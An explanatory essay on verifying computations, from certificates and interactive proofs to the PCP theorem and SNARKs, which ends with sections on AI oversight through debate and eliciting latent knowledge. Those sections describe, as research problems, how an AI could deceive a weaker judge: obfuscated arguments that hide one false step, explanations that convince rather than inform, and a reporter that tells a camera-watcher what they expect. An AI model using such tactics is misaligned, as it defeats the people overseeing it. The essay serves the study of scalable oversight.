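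Testing a program in advance shows how it does on the inputs somebody tried. A checker checks the one answer the user is about to rely on, so a program with many flaws can still be useful.

McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer surveyed a related approach in 2011. A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with each answer, which makes the answer simple to check. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 8051 and 8633 is 97. The user can confirm by division that 97 divides both, but this doesn't rule out a larger common divisor. So the program also supplies the numbers 14 and 15, and the user confirms that 14 × 8633 − 15 × 8051 = 97. Any number that divides both 8051 and 8633 must divide the left-hand side, and therefore 97, so no common divisor can be larger than 97.

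John Cook notes that some optimization problems have certificates showing that a solution is the best possible, so a phone could verify what a large computer had found. Suppose a workshop earns 3 on each table and 2 on each chair, and can make at most 4 items a day, including at most 3 tables. An AI recommends 3 tables and 1 chair, for a profit of 11. To prove this is the best plan, it tells the user to double the limit on items and add the limit on tables. With *x* tables and *y* chairs, that gives 2(*x* + *y*) + *x* ≤ 8 + 3, or 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11. The left-hand side is the profit, so no plan can earn more than 11.

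George Necula's proof-carrying code, from 1997, applies the idea to programs. A recipient who wants to run a stranger's code first publishes a safety policy, for example that the code may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the code what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof step by step. The recipient has to trust their own checker, but not the supplier or the supplier's tools. If someone alters the code on the way, either the check fails or the altered code still obeys the policy. Safe code can still be useless, since a network filter might stay within its permitted memory but discard the wrong messages.

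### Universal claims without known certificates

Primality, greatest common divisors and the workshop's profit have short certificates whatever the answer is, but some problems are not known to. Suppose an organiser wants to divide some people into two groups so that no two friends are in the same group. A successful division is a certificate that this is possible. When it is impossible, there is always a closed loop of an odd number of people, each a friend of the next, and that loop is a certificate that no division works. With three groups, a successful division is still easy to check, but nobody knows a form of short certificate that covers every case in which no division works.

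Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates make up the class coNP. The standard example is deciding whether a formula is a tautology, that is, true under every assignment. If it isn't, an assignment that makes it false is a short certificate for "no". Most theorists think that NP and coNP are different, which Stephen Cook explains is equivalent to no formal proof system having short proofs of all tautologies. If the two classes are different, there are true claims for which even an all-knowing and perfectly honest AI could not give its user a short certificate.

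Confirming that a program has no flaw can be much harder than confirming that it has one. Suppose a program takes a 64-bit input, always finishes quickly, and should never produce a negative number. A single input that produces a negative number proves that the program has a flaw. To prove by testing that it has none, the user would have to try all 2⁶⁴ inputs, which would take about 585 years at a billion a second. There may well be a short proof for this program, but no known method guarantees one for every correct program. The step from "new" to "uncheckable" is therefore valid for some outputs, where the AI tells the user something true and valuable that nobody knows a practical way to confirm.

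The difficulty is worse for programs that take inputs of any length and might run forever, which most programming languages allow. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a program ever deletes a certain file. To find out whether some program Q ever finishes, they could write a program that runs Q with no access to the file and then deletes the file. This new program deletes the file if and only if Q finishes, so the test would solve the halting problem. Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can solve that problem, and John Wentworth used it as an example in the 2022 dispute over evaluation.

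Rice's theorem limits both finding and checking, but it limits finding more. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, compares two kinds of tool. An analyser takes a program and produces a true statement about it, the stronger the better. A verifier takes a program and a proposed statement, and answers "true" or "don't know". Neither tool can be perfect for statements about a program's behaviour, except in trivial cases. But anyone with an analyser can turn it into an equally powerful verifier by checking whether the proposed statement follows from the one the analyser produces. There is no general way to turn a verifier into an equally powerful analyser.

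The proof by Cousot and colleagues uses statements of the form "this program, given the input 0, finishes within *n* steps". A verifier can check such a statement by running the program for *n* steps. An analyser of equal power would have to find the smallest *n* or establish that there isn't one, which is the halting problem. The difference disappears if there are only finitely many possible statements, because the analyser can give each one to the verifier and keep the strongest that passes. However, the proof is about what is possible, not how long it takes, and trying every statement on a finite list could still take too long to be practical.

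A user who asks an AI for a program can also require a proof that it is correct. Rice's theorem applies to tests that must give the right answer for every possible program, but the user needs only one good program and can refuse any that arrives without a proof. The AI can write the program so that the proof is easy. For example, if a loop starts a counter at 10, lowers it by 1 on each pass and stops at 0, the proof that it finishes takes one line. Proof assistants can check much longer proofs. The user will reject some good programs that the AI could not prove correct, and a proof covers only what its specification requires, as with the collision-avoidance software that was correct for aircraft flying at exactly the same altitude.

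## Interactive proofs and proofs checked at a few random places, from 1985

The prover writes a certificate as a finished text, and the verifier reads it. In 1985 computer scientists proposed, in two separate papers, that the verifier should also ask questions, chosen by tossing coins. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, compared certificates to proofs that can be written down in a book, and interactive proofs to ones "explained in class", where listeners can ask about whatever they doubt. In László Babai's version, the verifier is King Arthur and the prover is the wizard Merlin. Babai and Moran (1988) describe Arthur as recognising Merlin's supernatural intellect but not trusting him. Someone using a very capable AI is in roughly the same position.

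### Asking questions with a hidden coin

Suppose an AI has the friendship networks of two schools with 1,000 pupils each, and claims that the networks have different shapes, meaning that no way of pairing the pupils of one school with those of the other makes all the friendships match. The claim covers an enormous number of pairings. A single working pairing would refute it at once, but in the 1980s nobody knew a kind of short proof that could confirm it in every case where it was true.

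Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, found a way to check by conversation the claim that two schools' networks have different shapes. The user secretly tosses a coin to choose a school, replaces its pupils' names with numbers in a random order, then shows the AI the numbered network and asks which school it came from. If the shapes differ, an AI with enough computing power can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the numbered network is equally likely to have come from either school, so the AI can only guess. If the user repeats the test 20 times, with a new coin toss and numbering each time, the chance that every guess is right is 1 in 1,048,576.

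In general, an interactive proof is a conversation between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier who works in polynomial time. It must have two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, some prover can get the verifier to accept with a probability of at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept with a probability of more than 1/3, whatever its strategy.

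The exact fractions don't matter, because the verifier can repeat the conversation and go by the majority of the results. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff point out that the verifier has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses, and doesn't need to trust the prover or even know what program the prover runs.

Coin tosses and questions give a verifier far more power together than separately. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, explains that if the verifier tossed no coins, the prover could predict every question and write out the conversation in advance as a certificate. Most theorists believe that if the verifier tossed coins but asked nothing, the class of provable claims would be no larger than NP.

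In the example of the schools, the user has to hide the coin from the AI. In Babai's system, Merlin sees all of Arthur's coin tosses, but Goldwasser and Sipser proved in 1986 that the two kinds of system can prove exactly the same claims. In both, the verifier must do the tossing, and Babai and Moran note that this makes it hard for third parties to accept the outcome. Unlike a certificate, which convinces anyone who reads it, a record of 20 correct answers about the two schools convinces only someone who trusts that the user tossed a coin and didn't tell the AI how it landed.

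### Convincing without informing

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also asked how much a verifier learns from a proof. Under their definition, a message conveys knowledge only if it gives the result of a computation that its receiver could not feasibly perform. A hundred random bits carry 100 bits of information in Shannon's sense but convey no knowledge, since the receiver could have produced them by tossing coins. Their example is a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could make up conversations that nobody could tell from the real ones, there would be no point in phoning.

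A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the claim is true. Suppose the AI now claims that the two schools' networks have the same shape, and it has a pairing that shows this but will not reveal it.

1. The AI numbers the first school's pupils in a random order and sends the numbered network to the user.
2. The user tosses a coin to choose one of the schools.
3. The AI shows how the numbered network matches the school that the user chose.

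If the shapes differ, the numbered network cannot match both schools, so the AI fails at least half the time. If they are the same, the AI can always answer. The user sees only a random numbering of one school, which the user could have produced alone by tossing the coin first and then numbering the pupils of whichever school came up. The conversation is convincing only because the AI had to send the network before it knew which school the user would choose.

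The definition must also cover verifiers who cheat. In the earlier conversation about schools with different shapes, an honest user learns nothing from the AI's answers because the user already knows which school's network they sent. But a dishonest user could send the network of a third school and find out whether it matched one of the first two. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989, journal version) discusses the same weakness in an example about square numbers. It therefore counts a proof as zero-knowledge only if no polynomial-time verifier, even one that breaks the rules, can extract anything from the prover beyond the truth of the claim.

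Goldreich and colleagues proved that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption is possible. The claim that a formal theorem has a proof of at most a million symbols is in NP, since the proof is a certificate. An AI could therefore convince a mathematician that it had such a proof without revealing any of it. Blum (1986) called his paper on this *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*. The mathematician would become almost certain that the theorem was true but learn nothing about why, and would be no better able to prove the next one. So a user can check a claim without understanding how anyone could have found it.

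### The sum-check protocol

Most of the stronger results rely on the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in 1989. It lets a verifier confirm the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of zeros and ones without adding them up. Thaler's example is

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

Of the eight combinations, the four with x₁ = 0 contribute a total of 1 and the four with x₁ = 1 contribute a total of 11, so the sum is 12.

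The prover states this total. It then leaves the first variable open as X and adds up *g* over the four combinations of the other two. It sends the result, 8X³ + 2X + 1, as its first message. The verifier evaluates this at X = 0 and X = 1, getting 1 and 11, and checks that they add up to the stated total, 12.

This shows that the message agrees with the total, but both could be false. So the verifier picks a random value for X, say 2, at which the message gives 69. The prover must now show that *g*, with x₁ fixed at 2, adds up to 69 over the remaining four combinations. This is the original task with one variable fewer, so they repeat it for x₂ and then x₃. By then every variable has a value, and the verifier can calculate *g* directly.

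Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. These remainders form a number system called a finite field. If the prime is 101, the verifier has 101 values to choose from in each round. The table compares an honest prover with one that claims a total of 13, when the verifier happens to pick 2, 3 and 6.

| Step | Honest prover, total 12 | Dishonest prover, total 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
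| First message | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Value at 2 | 69 | 71 |
| Second message | 34 + X | 34 + 3X |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 34 + 35 = 69 | 34 + 37 = 71 |
| Value at 3 | 37 | 43 |
| Third message | 16 + 5X | 16 + 11X |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 16 + 21 = 37 | 16 + 27 = 43 |
| Value at 6 | 46 | 82 |
| Verifier calculates g(2, 3, 6) | 46, so accepts | 46, so rejects |

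The dishonest prover cannot send the true first polynomial, because that polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 12 rather than 13. The prover has to send a false polynomial, which commits it to a false value at 2, and so to another false polynomial in the next round. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes the original version of the protocol in the same way. One false statement forces Merlin to make further false statements about smaller and smaller problems, until Arthur can check the last one himself.

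The prover escapes only if a false polynomial happens to agree with the true one at the value the verifier picks. Two different polynomials of degree *d* (the highest power of the variable) agree in at most *d* places. For *v* variables, each with degree at most *d*, and a field F with |F| values, the chance of escape over the whole conversation is therefore at most

*v* × *d* / |F|

In the example this is 3 × 3 / 101, or about 9%. Thaler notes that practical systems often use fields of 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶ values. With 2¹²⁸ values, the chance would be below 1 in 10³⁷. As with Freivalds' test, the verifier must choose each value only after receiving the message.

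### From sums to logic

To apply the protocol to logic, the verifier turns a formula into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not P" becomes 1 − P, "P and Q" becomes P × Q, and "P or Q" becomes 1 − (1 − P)(1 − Q). The polynomial equals 1 when an assignment makes the formula true and 0 otherwise, so its sum over all assignments of zeros and ones is the number of satisfying assignments. For Stephen Cook's formula with four brackets, the sum is 9 out of a possible 16. In the last step, the verifier evaluates the polynomial at values such as P = 57, which have no meaning in logic but are easy to substitute.

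An AI can therefore prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment by proving that the sum is 0, using a prime larger than the number of assignments. It can prove that a formula is a tautology by doing the same for the formula's negation. Most theorists think some tautologies have no short certificate, but an AI with enough computing power could still convince the user of any of them by answering questions. Users can therefore check more true claims than the theory of certificates suggests.

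Specialists had not expected this. Babai admits he had thought it plausible that interactive proofs did not cover coNP. On 27 November 1989 Nisan announced by e-mail that a hard counting problem had an interactive proof with several provers. By 11 December Nisan, Lund, Fortnow and Karloff had a version with one prover, which they announced by e-mail on 13 December. According to Babai, perhaps more than a dozen people then raced to find out how much further the method went.

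Adi Shamir won. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that these are exactly the problems with interactive proofs. The class includes questions about who can force a win in many board games with a limited number of moves. To claim that White can win is to claim that White has some move such that, for every reply by Black, White has some further move, and so on. A written strategy would have to cover every sequence of replies, so it could be exponentially long, but a prover can establish the claim in a polynomial number of messages. (Later proposals for AI debate drew on this part of the theory.)

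Counting needs only sums, whereas "for every reply" turns into a product. Each product can double the degree of the polynomial, so after 50 of them the messages could be too long to send. Shamir rewrote the formula so that the degrees stay low. The other half of the proof is easier, because a computer can work out the best prover's chance of success by going through all possible conversations one at a time. This takes a very long time but needs only polynomial memory.

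The theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. For example, the earlier claim that a program with a 64-bit input never produces a negative number amounts to the claim that a certain sum is 0, and a verifier could confirm this in a fairly short conversation. But a prover that used the protocol in this direct way would have to consider all 2⁶⁴ inputs, which is as much work as testing the program on every one.

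### Two provers and exponentially long certificates

In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson added more provers. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but none can hear what the verifier asks the others. A single prover can adapt each answer to all the earlier questions, but two provers questioned separately, like suspects in different rooms, risk contradicting each other unless both answer from the same fixed story.

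Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that polynomial-time verifiers with two or more provers can check every claim in NEXP, and nothing beyond it. NEXP is like NP except that the certificate may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. For instance, the organiser in the earlier example, who wants to divide people into three groups with no two friends in the same group, might have 2¹⁰⁰ people and a short program that computes whether any two are friends. A successful division would be a list with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, which nobody could read. Two provers can still convince the organiser that such a division exists, by answering a modest number of questions about an encoded version of the list.

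This result, MIP = NEXP, shows without any unproven assumption that interaction extends what a user can check, because theorists have known since the 1970s that NEXP is larger than NP. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP.

### The PCP theorem

Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser showed that having several provers is equivalent to having one very long written proof in which the verifier looks up a few entries. The entries are fixed in advance, so they cannot be changed to suit the verifier's questions, just as separated provers cannot change their answers to suit them. Researchers then tried to adapt this result to NP, where the proof has to be short enough for somebody to write.

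The outcome was the PCP theorem, where PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". Arora, Lund and colleagues, in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, proved that for some fixed whole number *q*,

NP = PCP(O(log *n*), *q*)

The equation means that every true claim in NP has a proof that a verifier can check by reading only *q* bits of it, where *q* stays the same however long the proof is. The verifier chooses which bits to read by tossing a number of coins proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the claim. That many tosses are enough to pick a place in a proof of polynomial length. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true claim, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false claim with a probability of at least 1/2.

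In *How NP Got a New Definition*, Arora imagines a mathematician who circulates a proof of several thousand pages that colleagues would need years to check. A computer could rewrite the proof so that they needed to read as few as 3 bits, or 300 bits to reduce the chance of accepting a wrong proof to about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If an ordinary proof has one wrong line in 10,000, a reader who checks three random lines will find the error only about 0.03% of the time. Copying every line many times would not help, because one line in 10,000 would still be wrong. The rewriting therefore has to spread any error over much of the text.

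Error-correcting codes do something similar for messages on a noisy line. One such code takes a string of binary digits and lists, for every possible set of its positions, whether the digits there add up to an odd number (1) or an even number (0). For two strings of three digits, the lists are:

| Positions added | 101 | 111 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| first | 1 | 1 |
| second | 0 | 1 |
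| third | 1 | 1 |
| first, second | 1 | 0 |
| first, third | 0 | 0 |
| second, third | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 1 |

The strings differ in one digit, but the lists differ in four of their eight entries. With this code, the lists for any two different strings differ in exactly half their entries, however long the strings are.

The verifier can use the list to test many requirements at once. Suppose the string's first and second digits must add up to 1, its second and third to 1, and its first and third to 0, where an odd sum counts as 1 and an even sum as 0. The string 101 meets all three requirements, but 111 fails the first two. The verifier adds together a random selection of the requirements, which gives a single requirement about one entry in the list. For example, if the selection is just the first requirement, the entry for "first, second" must be 1, but for 111 it is 0. If a string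 breaks any of the requirements, this test detects it half the time, however many requirements there are.

A dishonest prover might write a list that does not come from any string. To catch this, the verifier picks two random sets of positions and looks up the entry for each. It also looks up the entry for the set of positions that belong to exactly one of the two. This third entry should be the sum of the other two, so the test reads three bits. Arora explains that if a list differs from every genuine one in some fraction of its entries, it fails the test with probability at least half that fraction. A list that is wrong in only a few places can pass, but the verifier can correct for such errors by reading a few more entries.

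Requirements this simple are easy to solve anyway, but similar lists of products of digits extend the method to every problem in NP. These lists are exponentially long. To keep the proof polynomial in length, Arora, Lund and colleagues combined this method with codes based on polynomials, which are much shorter but make the verifier read more. They then used a second verifier, which reads very little, to check the work of the first. *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2007) gives a different proof of the same result. It starts from a list of requirements of which a proof of a false claim might break only one, and repeatedly rewrites the list to raise the share that any such proof must break, until a few random checks are likely to find a broken one.

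### One reliable computer and many unreliable ones

While work towards the PCP theorem was under way, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) concluded in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* that, in their system, "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", even if the supercomputers run powerful but unreliable software on untested hardware. The supercomputers do the work and add an encoded record of it, which the PC checks at a few random places. Users have to trust only the PC's checking program, which is small and the same for every task.

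The checking time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the record's length. Babai and colleagues point out that the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is less than 300. Encoding lengthens a record from N to N¹⁺ᵋ, where ε can be any number above zero. A smaller ε makes the encoded record shorter but raises the power in the checking time.

They also suggest that the machine need not write out the whole encoded record, because a program could calculate whichever entries the checker asks for. The program might adapt its answers to the questions, so the checker also runs a separate copy, asks it one of the same questions, chosen at random, and rejects if the answers differ. This is the two-prover method again, and it works even if the copies agreed on a strategy in advance, as two copies of one AI effectively would, as long as neither can find out what the checker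 asked the other.

### Delegated computation and succinct proofs

Researchers took more than a decade to apply the theory to ordinary tasks. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed an interactive proof for a client who pays a server to run a long computation. The server works in polynomial time, and the client in roughly the time it takes to read the input. (They call such a prover a "muggle" because it lacks Merlin's unlimited computing power.) The server treats the computation as a series of layers, each calculated from the one before. Sum-check reduces a claim about the last layer to a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input, which the client already has. The client's work grows with the number of layers, so the method saves the most work on computations that consist of many parallel parts.

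Designers of other systems want proofs much shorter than any ordinary certificate. ZKProof (2020), a body that works on standards for zero-knowledge proofs, notes strong evidence that interactive proofs cannot be this short for all claims in NP. Designers therefore settle for arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. In a design by Joe Kilian, the prover writes a long PCP but sends only a short cryptographic fingerprint of it. The verifier then asks for a few entries, and the prover returns them with evidence that they match the fingerprint. To change an entry afterwards, the prover would have to find two texts with the same fingerprint, which should be infeasible.

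The prover can also calculate the verifier's "random" questions from a fingerprint of its own messages, since it can't predict the fingerprint before writing them. The two then don't need to interact, so anyone can check the proof later. Cryptographers call such a proof a SNARK, for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge".

Thaler writes that the first general-purpose methods, if implemented naively, would have taken the prover trillions of years even for very short computations. Provers have since become much faster. Thaler reports in *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* that the SNARKs with the fastest known provers rely on sum-check. For a polynomial with 30 variables and degree 3 in each, adding up the values directly takes 2³⁰ evaluations, or about 1.1 billion. By Thaler's formula, a prover needs about 4.3 billion evaluations to compute all its messages.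 The messages contain 120 numbers in total, less than 2 kilobytes in a field with 2¹²⁸ values. The verifier does a few hundred simple operations and evaluates the polynomial once.

The prover's overhead is much larger for ordinary programs, because it first has to express every step of the program as equations. As of 2025, systems that could prove the result of any compiled program typically needed between ten thousand and a million times as much computing as running it. On the same machine, proving the result of a one-second program would take between about three hours and twelve days. The verifier can have much less to do. A SNARK that Jens Groth published in 2016 has proofs of under 200 bytes, which a laptop can check in a few milliseconds however long the program ran. But the system depends on a set-up that uses secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Many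 uses of such proofs are in blockchains, where the statements to prove are fairly simple and many users have to check them.

The assumption that the prover's computing power is limited matters more if the prover is an AI that may be better at cryptography than anyone who designed the system. The discoveries about cryptographic systems that AI companies disclosed in late 2026 show that such assumptions can be wrong, though they were not reported to affect SNARKs. Sum-check and the PCP theorem do not depend on this assumption.

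### What the prover and the user must supply

All of these methods require the user to state the claim exactly. Arora warns journal editors that the PCP theorem applies only to proofs in a formal system, "since computers do not understand English". Babai and colleagues add that a complete formal theorem has to include all the definitions and axioms it uses, which makes it very long and ugly, although computers can cope with that. Their checker also needs the theorem itself to be written in an error-correcting code, because it reads only a few places and might otherwise accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem.

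Babai and colleagues also stress that their method checks a computation as the user specified it, and that a poor specification can make the prover's task needlessly hard. If a user wants to know whether a number is composite (not prime) and asks for a divisor as evidence, the prover has to find one, even though it could show much faster by other means that the number is composite.

Running an AI model is a computation, so a company could in principle supply a succinct proof that a certain model produced a certain answer. If the answer is a recommended medical treatment, the proof would show that nobody had altered it or substituted a cheaper model, but not that the treatment would help the patient. To prove that, somebody would first have to turn "this treatment is best for this patient" into an exact statement. Researchers disagree about how far easy checking extends to tasks that nobody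 can state exactly.

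## How AI oversight took up these results, 2008 to 2021, and what became of each idea

An interactive proof works even if the prover is far more capable than the verifier. In 2008 writers on AI safety were discussing a similar gap between people and future machines, and in 2018 three researchers applied complexity theory to it. The subject is now called scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors could not do themselves.

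### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge recalled an editor telling him that nobody could write a story about a superhumanly intelligent person. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same idea to chess programs. Anyone who could predict every move of a superhuman program could play as well as it does by making those moves. Its programmers therefore give up the ability to predict its every move, but they become more confident that it will win as it gets stronger.

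Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, developed the point in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). In his example, Garry Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky can only guess at the best move in each position, so he would guess the same move for either player. His belief that Kasparov is better is a prediction about how the game will end. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city can predict where they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

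In *Expected Creative Surprises*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky imagines a program that picks moves at random, using the probabilities he would give to each of Kasparov's possible moves. He would find the program's next move exactly as hard to predict as Kasparov's, but he would expect the program to play much worse because it would sometimes blunder.

A user can therefore know the result without knowing the steps in advance. A chess program's moves are new to its user, but anyone who knows the rules can see who has won. Predicting the winner before the game ends requires knowing whether the program is trying to win, as well as how well it plays. In Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a passenger to the airport, the passenger must know that the friend wants them to catch the flight. A driver with other plans could use the same skill to take them somewhere else. If a user doesn't know an AI's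 aims, its ability is no reason to expect a good result, so the user has to check the output, preferably before acting on it.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to judge an answer before acting on it. Their first example is the board game Go. If the program AlphaZero recommends a move, a weaker player cannot tell whether it is good. But the player can have two copies of AlphaZero play out the game from that move, each choosing its best reply. Even a novice can see which side has the higher score at the end.

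Debate does the same with questions. Two AIs each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train AIs on this zero-sum game, and a trained AI could then answer questions without a debate each time. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

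Counting primes shows how a debate can narrow a large dispute to one small step. Suppose Alice, one of the AIs, claims that there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are 6. Bob, the other AI, disputes her claim, so Alice must say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 7, so at least one is false, and Bob points to it. They then do the same with that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts for the halves | Half that Bob disputes |
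| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice ends up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check her additions and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. If Alice had told the truth at the start, she could have given true counts throughout, and Bob would have had nothing false to point to. A debate about all the numbers with up to 60 binary digits, of which there are more than 10¹⁸, would take 60 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number. In the sum-check protocol, one false total also forces further false claims, but the verifier's random choices replace Bob's.

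A judge working alone would have to redo Alice's count. In debate, the judge has help from a second system, as capable as the first, that gains by exposing the first system's errors. If debate works, users may be able to check an output even when they could not find its flaws themselves.

In theory, debate can solve the same problems as interactive proofs. Irving and colleagues showed that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. With a single AI that supplies an answer and evidence, such a judge can decide only problems in NP. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is an algorithm that makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, and they worry that people may reject a true argument because it conflicts with what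 they already believe.

"AI Safety via Debate" reported an experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a lying player, each committed to one digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. But the players' advantage over the judge was that they could see the whole image, whereas the proposal is for AIs that reason better than their judge.

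### Long arguments with one hidden error

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tried debate with people in every role. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had each got at least one much easier physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement, which would have no record of the later debate. Like questioning two provers separately, this extends debate's theoretical reach from PSPACE to NEXP.

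Barnes and Christiano could not stop one trick, which they call an obfuscated argument. Suppose Bob claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It is really the product of two 300-digit primes, and Alice has run a test that shows it is not prime. Bob argues that the number has no factor between 1 and some large number X, and none from X up to its square root. One of these statements is false, but Alice can't say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano think she might still win this particular debate by explaining that her test is much easier than factoring.

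The trick is harder to answer in a longer argument. Suppose Bob has to defend a false claim F. He picks a statement A whose truth neither debater knows, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, only the first is false, because formal logic counts "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. Bob then supports each assertion with two more, chosen so that a true assertion splits into two true ones and a false assertion into one true and one false. After 20 rounds he has 1,048,576 assertions, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checked 1,000 of them at random would find the false one about 0.1% of the time.

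Alice knows that the argument is wrong, but all she can say is that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Almost every step of the flawed argument is right, so the judge can hardly tell it from a correct one by checking steps. Barnes and Christiano's debaters could build flawed arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. The PCP theorem solves this problem for formal proofs, but the physics arguments were in ordinary language.

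Obfuscated arguments greatly reduce what debate can establish. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, judges can trust only conclusions in the class MA, claims that a verifier can check by reading a written proof and making random choices. On this analysis, two debaters with realistic computing power can establish roughly what one prover could establish in writing.

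### Knowledge without a checkable argument

Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts are often right to be confident in a conclusion they could not prove step by step to a layperson. A physicist may trust an approach because it has worked on hundreds of earlier problems. An AI trained on large amounts of data may have much knowledge of this kind.

Paul Christiano introduced the term "inaccessible information" for such cases in 2020. *Introduction to inaccessible information* defines it roughly as anything a model knows that an outsider cannot reliably learn. Suppose an AI predicts that a man will refuse ice cream today. Its user can check the prediction by offering him some, but cannot check the AI's explanation so easily. The AI may have found that he refuses every third day, but the user may be more convinced by the explanation that he refuses on cold days and today is cold. If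 developers reward convincing explanations, they may train the AI to produce those instead of true ones.

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit Christiano had founded, published a report on how to train an AI to say what it knows, a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI could know in advance that the diamond would be gone, yet correctly predict a camera image that would reassure anyone who saw it.

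Developers could train a second component, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases where people know the answer. One possible reporter would translate the AI's internal information into answers, while another would predict what a person watching the cameras would say. If the human answers used in training were correct, both would score perfectly. They would differ only when the cameras misled people, which is when the owner most needs the truth. The Center's report gave a counterexample to every training method it considered.

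The vault example supports the original argument better than factoring does. The answer "the diamond is gone" is valuable, the user did not know it, and nothing the user can see confirms it. Still, the user could check it by opening the vault or by installing a sensor that the thief had not planned for.

### Theorems for debaters with limited computing power

In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half of each range Alice has miscounted. A debater with unlimited computing power would always know, but a real one may not. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed part of this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Under their protocols, the debater arguing for the right answer has the higher expected score even if it can do only a feasible amount of computing and its opponent can do exponentially more.

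The theorem assumes that a person can judge every step of some computation that reaches the answer, and that the honest debater can carry out the whole computation. If the human judgements are partly random, the answer must also not depend too sensitively on their exact probabilities. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) explains how the main assumption can fail. An AI may reach its answer by a short computation in its own terms, but be unable to produce a version that people could judge because that version would be far too long.

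Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits of the debate the judge must read grows only as the logarithm of the question's length. For example, suppose Alice claims that a computation of 2³⁰ simple logical steps, about a billion, gives the answer 0. She writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge can settle the dispute by reading 33 bits, 30 to identify the step and three for its result and two inputs. The proof again assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so Bob can always find the faulty step.

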